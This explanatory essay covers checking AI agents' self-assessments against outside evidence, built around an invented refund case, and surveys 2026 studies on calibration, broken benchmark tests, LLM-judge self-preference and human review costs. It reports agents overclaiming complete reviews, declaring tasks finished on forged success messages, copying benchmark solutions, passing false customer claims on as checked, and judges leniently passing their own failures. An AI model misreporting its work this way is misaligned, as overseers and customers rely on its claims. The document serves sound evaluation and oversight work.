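|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the task | about 70% | 99% | about 64% |
| Average estimate after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | about 61% | about 62% | about 47% |
| AUROC before the task | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) |
| AUROC after the task | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |
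| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

(The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. The paper gives none for Gemini's ordinary estimates before and after the task.)

All three models were much too optimistic about their own success. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so a reviewer who trusted high estimates would miss most of the failures. The opposite error was much rarer, with only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks below 30%.

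As mentioned earlier, estimates made before the task discriminated slightly better than those made after it, and this held for all three models. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The assessor first gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the assessor raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the assessor from how difficult the task was. But the intervals overlap almost entirely, and most include 0.5. This evidence is too weak to justify dropping reviews after the task, though it does suggest that they add less than one would expect.

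An early estimate is also less useful for ranking several attempts at the same task than for ranking different tasks. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent's confidence at the first step, before any feedback from its surroundings, did not predict which attempt at a given task would succeed. This was still true after training had improved the ranking of tasks. Without that training, the agent in one test gave 50% at the first step for each of 64 tasks, and it began to rank tasks well only after the first feedback. Kaddour and colleagues' assessor, by contrast, could explore the project before answering. The refund company should probably let its agent read the order and the customer's history before asking for an early estimate. Even then, the estimate would help the company find difficult refunds but not choose between two attempts at the same refund.

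A fall in an agent's confidence during a task was not a reliable sign of failure. GPT's average estimate fell from 67% a quarter of the way through to 47% at three quarters, and Claude's fell from 58% to 17%, which was below its real success rate. But the averages for successful and failed tasks stayed within five points of each other throughout. The only statistically significant link between the size of the fall and the result was that Claude's estimate fell more on tasks it solved (46 points on average) than on tasks it failed (38 points). A company that stopped a run whenever confidence dropped sharply would therefore have stopped a larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones. Gemini's estimates became better at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, but the amount by which its confidence fell had no significant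 relationship with success.

### What asking for bugs achieves

Kaddour and colleagues measured calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts the cases into groups with similar stated probabilities, such as 80% to 90%. In each group, one takes the gap between the average stated probability and the actual success rate, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

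ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × |average stated probability − success rate|

Suppose the refund agent states 99% confidence in its 900 unflagged cases, of which 87% are right, and 20% confidence in its 100 flagged cases, of which 20% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.12 and 0, so the ECE is 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.11, where 0 would be perfect calibration. When nearly all estimates are too high, as they were in this experiment, the ECE is close to the difference between average confidence and average success.

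Asking the agent to look for bugs when it reviewed its work after the task reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed patches that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. One of the failed patches was supposed to add a book identifier to search results. An ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer asked to look for bugs gave it 25%, because it found another function that would leave the identifier out of the results.

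This kind of review took about 23 steps instead of 13 and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23. At those prices, the refund company would pay an extra $290 a week for its 1,000 cases, though a refund should be cheaper to review than a patch.

The benefit varied by model. Looking for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by almost the same amount on failed and successful patches (11 or 12 points). A nearly uniform cut like this makes an assessor look better calibrated whenever its estimates are too high, even if it has learned nothing about any particular patch. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and Gemini's by 18 and 5, so their searches seem to have found real faults. With only 100 tasks, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.09 and 0.18).

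### Why rescaling does not help reviewers

There is a cheaper way to subtract the optimism. If a company knows how past cases turned out, it can learn what the agent's "90%" usually means and replace the number. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

rescaled probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × score + *b*))

Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT's ordinary reviews after the task, and the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 that they got by asking for bugs. (An error of one point on 100 tasks is suspiciously good. They probably fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks, in which case new tasks would give a worse figure.)

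But rescaling doesn't make the scores any better at separating correct patches from wrong ones. As long as *a* is positive, the cases stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. If successes and failures have nearly the same scores, the best-fitting *a* is close to zero, and every case gets roughly the overall success rate. For GPT, most patches would get about 35%, which is as little help to a reviewer as "80%" for every refund.

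In an invented example, the refund agent states 98% confidence in 500 of a week's cases and gets 82% of them right. It states 90% confidence in the other 500 and gets 78% right. Rescaling changes 98% to 82% and 90% to 78%, which reduces the ECE from 0.14 to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.53, the same as Gemini's before the task. If people then review the 500 cases with lower confidence, they find 110 of the 200 errors, compared with about 100 if they reviewed 500 cases at random.

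The company could still use the rescaled number to decide that an agent with a 78% chance of success shouldn't handle large payments. It could also multiply the corresponding chance of failure by the number of cases to estimate how many refunds went wrong this week. It would need to refit the curve when the agent changes, which is one reason for the record to include the agent's version. It would also need a separate curve for each way of asking, because an assessor's 80% means something different if it has looked for bugs first.

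Calibration is easy to repair, so a team should choose between ways of asking mainly by their discrimination. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the task increased overconfidence but gave the best AUROC of any method for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65). A team could use the higher estimate and rescale it to correct the overconfidence. I would not be surprised if the advantage disappeared in a larger experiment, though, because this one compared six methods on 100 tasks, and the best of six will often owe part of its lead to luck.

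### Faulty tests in the benchmark

These results depend on the benchmark's tests, many of which were faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Software engineers, working five to a task, classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

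Some tests require details that the task never mentions, so they reject patches that do what the task asked. An assessor that calls such a patch correct is right, but Kaddour and colleagues' method would count it as overconfident. In the extreme case, if 30 of their 100 tasks had such tests and the agents' patches for all 30 were correct but rejected, GPT's true success rate would be 65% instead of 35%.

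A less extreme assumption is that the tests rejected every solution to the 30 broken tasks, but the agents solved those tasks about as often as the other 70. GPT passed 35 of the other 70, so its true success rate would be 50%. The table shows how far the average estimate after the task exceeds the success rate under each assumption.

| Assumption | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
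|---|---|---|---|
| The tests are right | 38 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| The agents were right equally often on broken tasks | 23 points | 46 points | 22 points |
| The agents were right on every broken task | 8 points | 25 points | 4 points |

Gemini would be overconfident even in the extreme case. GPT and Claude might not be, because a random sample of 100 tasks could easily contain 35 or more broken ones.

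But the extreme case is very unlikely, because the agents would have had to solve every broken task while failing many of the sound ones. Some faults also make a task easier to pass, since a test that checks too little will accept an incomplete patch. For 9.4% of all tasks, this was the fault the engineers named most often, which leaves about 25% with other faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit in which one person estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

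Models' later scores give another reason to doubt the extreme case. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading models on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks rejected every correct patch, a model could not have scored above 70% by solving tasks properly. Models must therefore be able to pass at least a third of the broken tasks somehow. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from projects' histories. If any agents in the experiment did this, their real success rates were lower than the official ones, and their overconfidence was worse.

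Faulty tests can also hide a model's ability to tell its successes from its failures, because even a perfect assessor would seem to confuse the two if some correct patches were marked as failures. If we again assume that 30 of GPT's 65 failures were correct patches, and that their estimates looked like those of its other correct patches, its AUROC would be about 0.65 instead of 0.58 after the task, and about 0.72 instead of 0.62 before it. So the experiment may understate how well these models can rank their work, though with an AUROC of 0.65, a reviewer would still have to find many failures that the model had rated as likely successes.

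### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on the leading models of late 2026. The closest recent studies look at what agents claim to have done, without asking the agents for a probability.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a company's payment software before a release. The files were short enough for each model to read them all. The study counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Even by this generous standard, 67.9% of the 1,140 reviews were incomplete. In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that some files were unread. Claude Opus 5 disclosed this in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 of 59.

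These reports come from the agents that did the work, so they are closer to the refund agent's "I have paid the refund" than a fresh copy's estimate is. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. A model judge decided what each report claimed, and software established which files the agent had read.

Browser agents have a similar problem. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered web tasks to make them harder. Of the six agents that worked from the text of web pages, four declared the task finished in at least 99% of the altered runs, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared success in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those had failed, respectively, so their claims were no more reliable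 than those of the best of the other agents.

In one run that closely resembles case 417, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to a shop. It submitted the return, received a success message that the researchers had forged, and declared the task finished without checking the status of the order. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so a shop should expect lower failure rates than these in ordinary use. But an agent can also make the mistake of treating a tool's reply as proof of the result on an ordinary task.

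### Models marking their own work

A company could reduce the room for optimism by replacing the probability with small factual questions, as Ren and Ahn did. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether models answer such questions fairly about their own output. In one experiment, 12 models wrote programs for 177 problems. Each model then judged whether its own and the others' programs passed each of 5,685 tests. The researchers knew the right answers because they could run the tests.

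Pombal and colleagues measured how often a judge marked a test as passed when the program had failed it. They divided this rate for the judge's own programs by the average rate for programs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. GPT-5's ratio was 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct.

Both figures can be true because GPT-5 rarely failed. Its programs failed 337 tests, and it wrongly passed 128 of those failures, or 38%. That is 20 times its average of 1.9% for unrelated models' failures. But the accuracy figure covers about 68,000 verdicts on all 12 models' programs, and GPT-5's own failures account for only half a percent of those. If it had passed all 337, its accuracy would have fallen by about 0.3 percentage points. A company that checked only its assessor's accuracy would not notice that the assessor was passing so many of its own failures.

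The ratio can mislead as well. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures, the same share as GPT-5, but its ratio was only 1.7 because it also passed 22% of other models' failures. GPT-5's ratio is high because it is good at judging other models' work. If a company uses the same model as agent and assessor, GPT-5 and Haiku are equally bad at catching the agent's mistakes.

A strong model's mistakes may simply be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other capable model had failed, the ratio fell to between 5.5 and 12.3, depending on the other model. The difficulty of spotting the mistakes seems to explain only part of the gap. Each comparison rests on just over 200 tests, so the exact figures are uncertain.

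*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to earlier research. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a better one may be favouring itself, or may be unable to tell which is right. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured whether the judge chose it over the better answer as often. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. But Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own by 23 points, and about half of the results remained statistically significant.

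The models in that study are mostly old, and they chose between two answers instead of marking one. Pombal and colleagues used a similar control, comparing shared failures, and GPT-5's bias remained. The distinction matters to the refund company because the two problems have different remedies. Another model should catch more errors if the company's assessor is lenient towards its own work, but one of similar ability will miss many of the same errors if they are hard to see.

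Some of the leniency may come from being told who did the work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models score selections of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. Without labels, the models showed no clear preference for their own selections once the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness. The models scored selections labelled "your own selection" 0.29 to 0.57 points higher than those labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true. Taste matters less in judging refunds than stories, so the result may not fully carry over, but it is easy to leave the author's name out of the prompt. Hiding who did the work isn't possible in the session that did it, which is a modest argument for having a fresh copy assess it.

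*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on pairs of answers of similar quality and found that more capable models were often as biased toward their own answers as weaker models, or more so. Having the judges compare the answers on one criterion at a time reduced this bias by 31.5% on average. Pombal and colleagues also found that giving two judges more time to reason did not reduce their self-preference.

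A panel of models from different families helps more. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five such models, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20 to about 4, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. Using different families matters because GPT-5 was also lenient towards GPT-oss-120B, a model from the same family, with a ratio of about 12.

But the panel's members made some of the same mistakes. On tests that every program had failed, the judges wrongly passed the same ones more often than chance would predict. Kaddour and colleagues found a stronger pattern in predictions made before their coding tasks began. All three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. If every model on a panel took "accepted" to mean "paid", the panel would unanimously approve the refund in case 417, and only the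 ledger would show that the money had not moved.

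## Checking the self-assessment against outside evidence

A careful model that read the trace of case 417 might notice that "accepted" doesn't mean "paid" and call the agent's claim unsupported. But it couldn't find out whether the $80 had arrived, because that information isn't in the trace. A stronger model or a person reading the same trace couldn't find out either, but a simple program could by looking up the payment in the ledger.

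Salesforce, a business software company, built its benchmark CRMAgentBench to check what the agent changed in the system, not how the conversation sounded.

Some of the trace also counts as outside evidence. The reply "accepted" came from the payment tool, so as long as the agent can't edit the log, it is good evidence that the payment service received the request.

### Matching each claim to a source

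A team can check a self-assessment in four steps:

1. Split it into separate claims.
2. For each claim, name a source that could refute it.
3. Make sure that the agent can't write to that source.
4. If a claim has no such source, mark it as needing human judgement.

The second step is to look for a source that could *refute* the claim, because supporting evidence is too easy to find. If the agent writes "refund paid" in the order's notes, the note supports its claim but would be the same if the money had never moved.

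Here are the two claims from case 417, with three more that a refund agent might make:

| Claim | What could refute it | Who can change that source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I sent a payment request for $80." | The payment service's log | Payment service | True |
| "I have paid the refund." | The payment ledger | Payment service | False at 14:10 |
| "The customer returned the shoes." | The warehouse's scan of the parcel | Warehouse staff | True |
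| "The customer agreed to store credit." | The agent's notes on the order | The agent | Not yet checked; use the customer's own messages |
| "I explained the delay clearly." | Nothing | Nobody | Needs human judgement |

The third step takes some care because the agent has to be able to send payment requests, which affect the ledger. But it must not be able to mark a payment as complete. An engineer can test this by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to mark one as complete.

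Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran a test of this kind before every run of their experiment. They put a secret string on the server that held the true results. The computer running the experiment had to fetch the string, and the agent had to try and fail to get it, both over the network and from its own files. Without the first check, the agent's failure could have meant only that the server was down. They also searched the agent's output for the string in every cycle and never found it.

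Like the reviewer, the check needs to be able to return "unresolved" while a payment is pending, and it needs a set time to read the ledger again.

### Changing only what the evaluator can see

Park and Choi tested whether a better judge could make up for a lack of outside evidence. Their agent edited a website's sign-up pages to get more people to sign up. A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of synthetic users would sign up, based on whether the pages had a clear sign-up button, how large they were, how many steps they required and how much text they contained. The simulator reused the same random numbers throughout a run, so luck couldn't make a harmful change look helpful.

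In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. The system undid rejected changes. The agent's model, tools and task stayed the same, while Park and Choi compared three evaluators:

- One accepted a change whenever the agent edited the files and explained why this would help.
- One was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that could slow the page down.
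- One accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose.

Each evaluator governed three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but sign-ups did not rise in 30 of them (56%).

| | Agent's own report | Stronger model reading the files | Sign-up count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted changes that did not help | 10 | 4 | 0 |
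| Real improvements rejected | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Average sign-ups at the best point | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Average sign-ups at the end | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

(The counts in the first three rows follow from the paper's percentages. The average at the start was 33.3 sign-ups. The zeros in the last column are true by definition, since that evaluator used the same count that decided whether a change had helped.)

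In one run that relied on the agent's reports, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added praise from users above the sign-up button, an email box on the landing page and a customer's testimonial. All three additions are standard marketing advice. Sign-ups fell to 91, but the agent's record listed all six changes as improvements.

The stronger model accepted some bad changes and rejected some good ones. It accepted a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, but sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups because it suspected broken links. These were reasonable opinions about web design. The model could work out the size of a page from the files, but it read nothing that showed how much the synthetic users cared about page size. Overall, it accepted five of eight good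 changes and four of ten bad ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Park and Choi then gave the same model a task where success was visible in the files. The pages had to have a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The model made no mistakes, but even on this task, half of the changes accepted by the evaluator that relied on the agent's reports achieved nothing. In an earlier version, the model had seen only part of the files and no list of changes, and 17% of the changes it accepted were useless. Ren and Ahn's evaluators had a similar problem with long reports.

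A strong model can judge a claim well if the answer is in what it reads. The refund company could let a model check whether the message to the customer states the right amount, because the order is in the trace, but it shouldn't ask the model whether the money arrived.

The evaluator that used the sign-up count also told the agent the count after each cycle, which might have helped the agent think of better changes. To test this, Park and Choi did three more runs in which the agent learned only whether the evaluator had accepted its change. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the counts, and the individual results overlapped (104 to 122 and 92 to 130). Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from rejecting bad changes. Withholding the counts may also be safer in a long-running system, because an agent that sees them for long enough could work out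 how to satisfy the measure without doing what the company wants.

This is a preliminary pilot by two independent researchers, with one agent model, one judge model and three runs for each arrangement. Park and Choi also chose how much each property of the page mattered, and some of the judge's failure follows from that choice. They reply that plausible ideas often fail in real website experiments, which is a fair defence of the direction of the result but not of its size. They also changed their definition of a mistake. Their draft plan counted an accepted change as a mistake only if sign-ups stayed exactly the same. No evaluator made a mistake by that definition, because every unhelpful change the evaluators accepted reduced sign-ups. The new definition is more sensible, and Park and Choi disclose the change.

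Real sign-ups arrive late and vary from day to day, so a rule that accepts only an immediate increase would reject some good changes. Refunds are easier to check because it is clear whether a payment was completed.

### Successes that break the rules

If the company checks the ledger a day later and the $80 has arrived, case 417 will count as a success, even though the agent told the customer something false. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a "corrupt success" and tried to find out how common it is.

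Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. Success on τ-bench depends largely on the final state of a database. The researchers then had GPT-5 read each transcript along with the company's policy and check whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it said it had done, reported data such as prices and dates accurately, respected the customer's wishes, and answered the customer's questions. They kept a τ-bench success only if the agent passed all six checks.

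| | Success rate by τ-bench's standard | Success rate with all six conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the apparent successes broke at least one condition. The shop would also have chosen differently between Kimi and Mistral. Consistency fell even further. GPT-5 completed 58% of the shop's tasks in all four attempts by the ordinary standard, but only 24% when every attempt had to meet the six conditions.

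In one airline case, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked her up and found that her membership was "regular", but then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that described her as a Gold member. The database was unchanged, as it should have been, so the benchmark recorded a success. But the colleague would have read a false statement that appeared to have been checked. In another case, Kimi changed a booking correctly but told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight would leave at 5 p.m.

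The six extra verdicts came from a model, so they need checking too. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases that the judge had labelled corrupt and confirmed about 95% of them. This shows that most of those labels were right, but not how many violations the judge missed. It may well have missed more of GPT-5's violations, because the judge was GPT-5 itself, and Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 can be very lenient towards its own failures. The scoring is also severe, since an agent that describes a rule imprecisely fails just like one that makes an unauthorised payment. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future.

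The study doesn't contradict Park and Choi, because the best source depends on the claim being checked. The transcript is the best source for what the agent told the customer, and the database is best for what happened to the booking. For case 417, the company needs the transcript to locate the message and the ledger to confirm that it was false.

### When people agree with the judge

Researchers usually validate a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) shows how a judge can pass that test and still be useless for deciding whether an agent did its job.

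Three people rated 150 conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated the same conversations. The models' satisfaction ratings correlated with the people's at 0.85 and 0.83, about as closely as the people's ratings correlated with each other (0.85). But the agent had failed the task in 23 (57.5%) of the 40 conversations that the people rated as satisfying. The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so a satisfied rater was no evidence of success. Ratings of helpfulness, clarity and respect were no better as indicators of success.

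With only 40 satisfying conversations, the true failure rate among them could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 71%. But satisfaction also had a slightly negative correlation with success (−0.15) across all 150 conversations. Bodhwani and colleagues found a related problem in human ratings of maths tutoring, where 12 of the 31 most highly rated conversations ended in a wrong answer.

Bodhwani and colleagues got better results from a judge that was given the agent's tool calls and the goal, and asked whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the task. Over about 3,700 conversations, 40.2% of which had failed, only 20.0% of the ones it approved were failures, and its AUROC was 0.73. A judge that was given only the conversation and asked to rate satisfaction had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. The judges differed in both the question and the evidence they were given, so the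 comparison can't show which helped more. The first judge did less well on the 150 conversations that people had rated, where 30 of the 63 it approved had failed.

The judge ranked 25 agents in nearly the same order as the benchmark results (a correlation of 0.94), but it was less reliable at comparing similar agents. When two agents' success rates were within 10 percentage points of each other, it preferred the worse one in 31% of pairs. A company that has made a small change to an agent usually needs to make this kind of close comparison.

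Human agreement therefore validates an evaluator only for the question the reviewers answered and the evidence they had. If the reviewers of case 417 read only the trace, they may agree with the judge that the company has paid the refund, even if the ledger shows no payment. Before using its reviewers' verdicts as a standard for a judge, the company should check a sample of them against the ledger.

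The raters in *GAUGE* were judging how the conversation came across, so the paper doesn't show that people are bad at recognising success. Raters with access to the database might have done very well. For claims that no outside source can verify, such as whether a message was clear, human judgement is still the best standard available.

### When the outside check is wrong

Outside checks can be wrong too, even after experts have reviewed them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. Like SWE-bench Pro, it uses tests to judge changes to real software, and the agent sees a description of the fault but not the tests. Three software engineers independently reviewed each task before OpenAI included it.

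OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers audited each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, requiring one particular way of fixing the problem. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for things that the description never mentioned. The remaining faulty tasks had other problems.

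One narrow test depended on a function named "get_annotation". That name wasn't in the task description, so an agent that fixed the fault with a differently named function would fail. One wide test came from a change that fixed three separate faults, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly and failed because of the other two.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 faulty tasks, which is about 16% of the 500 even if all the others are sound.

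Passing the tests was not reliable evidence of skill either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had learned about the option from the software's later release notes. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and found many broken tasks there as well.

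Checks of a database can have similar faults. In another airline case from Cao and colleagues, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel her ticket, which the airline's rules did not allow. GPT-5 refused and offered to book her a new flight, which the rules did allow. She accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never made the booking. The benchmark recorded a success because the database hadn't changed. If GPT-5 had made the booking, it would have failed. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test after finding a policy loophole that served the customer better.

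A check can also measure the wrong thing accurately. In Park and Choi's experiment, the agent removed a step that asked people to verify their email address, and sign-ups rose by 7. That would be an improvement by the measure of the evaluator that counted sign-ups. But the output of the model that read the files had included an objection that the change would only increase the number of unverified accounts, which might well be right for a real business.

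### How to test a check

A team can start by running the check on work it knows is correct. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, which shows that the task is possible and that the check accepts a right answer. The refund company could make a correct $80 refund by hand in a test system and see whether the check passes it. It should also try unusual but acceptable refunds, such as $80 paid in two parts, because a check that is too narrow can still accept a single reference solution.

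The team should also try to fool the check. For an $80 refund, the bad examples might include a pending payment, a payment of $8, two payments of $80, a payment to the wrong customer, and a correct refund that also changes another order. They should also include a refund that the agent should have refused. As Anthropic points out, if the agent should act in every test, the team may end up with an agent that acts too often.

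Bodhwani and colleagues ran a similar test on whole agents. They handicapped some of them, for instance by limiting how many steps they could take, and checked whether the scores fell. The success rate dropped from 66% for the good agents to 5% for the worst group, but satisfaction ratings barely changed. The handicapped agent with the highest human rating (4.6 out of 7) stopped halfway through its task in one conversation. A team that ran this test on a satisfaction score would know not to use that score as a check.

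The bad examples used to test a check need to resemble the failures that occur in practice. Bodhwani and colleagues also tried a free check that only looked at whether the conversation had reached its end. It did slightly better than the paid judge on the handicapped agents, whose conversations often broke off. But it would have caught only 3.5% of 1,485 failures by ordinary agents, because nearly all of those conversations had ended normally.

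The number of examples limits what a team can conclude. If a check catches all of *n* bad examples, it could still miss up to about 3/*n* of similar failures (the usual upper limit at 95% confidence). With 50 bad examples and no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%. If the company has 200 wrong refunds a week, the check could miss 12 of them.

Once the check is in use, people should read some of the cases it marks as failures. The UK's AI Security Institute analyses transcripts as well as pass rates, because bugs sometimes stop an agent from solving a task and make it look less capable than it is. A task that every agent fails is especially suspect. Anthropic says that when a leading model never succeeds in many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. Cao and colleagues' results are a reason to read some of the passes too.

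The company should repeat these tests whenever a system that the check depends on changes. If the payment service renames "completed" to "settled", a check that searches for the old word will mark every successful refund as unresolved, and reviewers will spend time on refunds that have already arrived.

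## Choosing which cases people review

The ledger can show whether $80 arrived, but a person has to judge whether the agent should have approved the refund and whether it explained a delay clearly. The company has 1,000 refunds a week. People could review all of them, those where a mistake would cost the most, those the agent marks as doubtful, or a random sample.

To compare these rules, suppose that a review costs $4, an uncorrected error costs $50, and a reviewer who reads a wrong case finds and corrects the error 90% of the time. (These figures are invented too.)

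### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a case is wrong, *L* the cost of an error, *c* the cost of a review and *d* the reviewer's detection rate. If the company accepts the case unread, it expects to lose *pL*. If someone reviews it, the company pays *c* and still expects to lose (1 − *d*)*pL* through errors that the reviewer misses. The review is worthwhile when

*c* + (1 − *d*)*pL* < *pL*, or *p* > *c* / (*dL*)

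For the refund company, the threshold is 4 / (0.9 × 50), or 8.9%. An error that costs less than $4.44 is not worth a $4 review, even if the agent is certainly wrong.

The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections (cases where the machine declines to name a character), and used them to look for the best possible system. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in its modern form. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of *c*, the machine should reject whenever its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. This version assumes that every rejection carries the same penalty and leaves no errors, as if the reviewer never missed one. For refunds, it would set the threshold at 8% instead of 8.9%.

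Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct work, which a detection rate doesn't measure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for this by assigning every reviewed item the same probability *r* of being wrong after review. The threshold is then *r* + *c*/*L*. If 2% of refunds were wrong after review, the threshold would be 10%.

The agent is wrong on 80% of the cases it flags and 13.3% of the cases it doesn't. Both rates exceed the threshold under either formula, so the company should review everything. With no review, 200 errors cost $10,000 a week. Reviewing only the 100 flagged cases lowers the total to $6,800: $400 for reviews, $400 for the eight errors that reviewers miss, and $6,000 for the 120 errors in unflagged cases. Reviewing all 1,000 cases lowers the total to $5,000: $4,000 for reviews and $1,000 for the 20 errors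 that reviewers miss. Reviewing 100 random cases would lower the total only to $9,500, because only about 20 of them would be wrong.

Reviewing every case is cheapest only if reviewers stay careful. If reading ten times as many cases lowered their detection rate from 90% to below 72%, it would be cheaper for the company to review only the flagged cases.

### Expensive mistakes and limited time

In practice, some errors cost more than others. Suppose that 100 of the week's refunds are large and 900 are small, and that an error costs $275 on a large refund and $25 on a small one. The average error still costs $50, and the agent makes and flags errors at the same rates in both groups. The threshold becomes 1.6% for large refunds and 17.8% for small ones, so the small unflagged refunds are no longer worth reviewing.

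| Cases that people review | Reviews | Weekly cost if every error costs $50 | Weekly cost if errors cost $275 or $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| A random 100 | 100 | $9,500 | $9,500 |
| Flagged | 100 | $6,800 | $6,800 |
| Large | 100 | $9,500 | $5,450 |
| Flagged or large | 190 | $6,620 | $4,190 |
| All | 1,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

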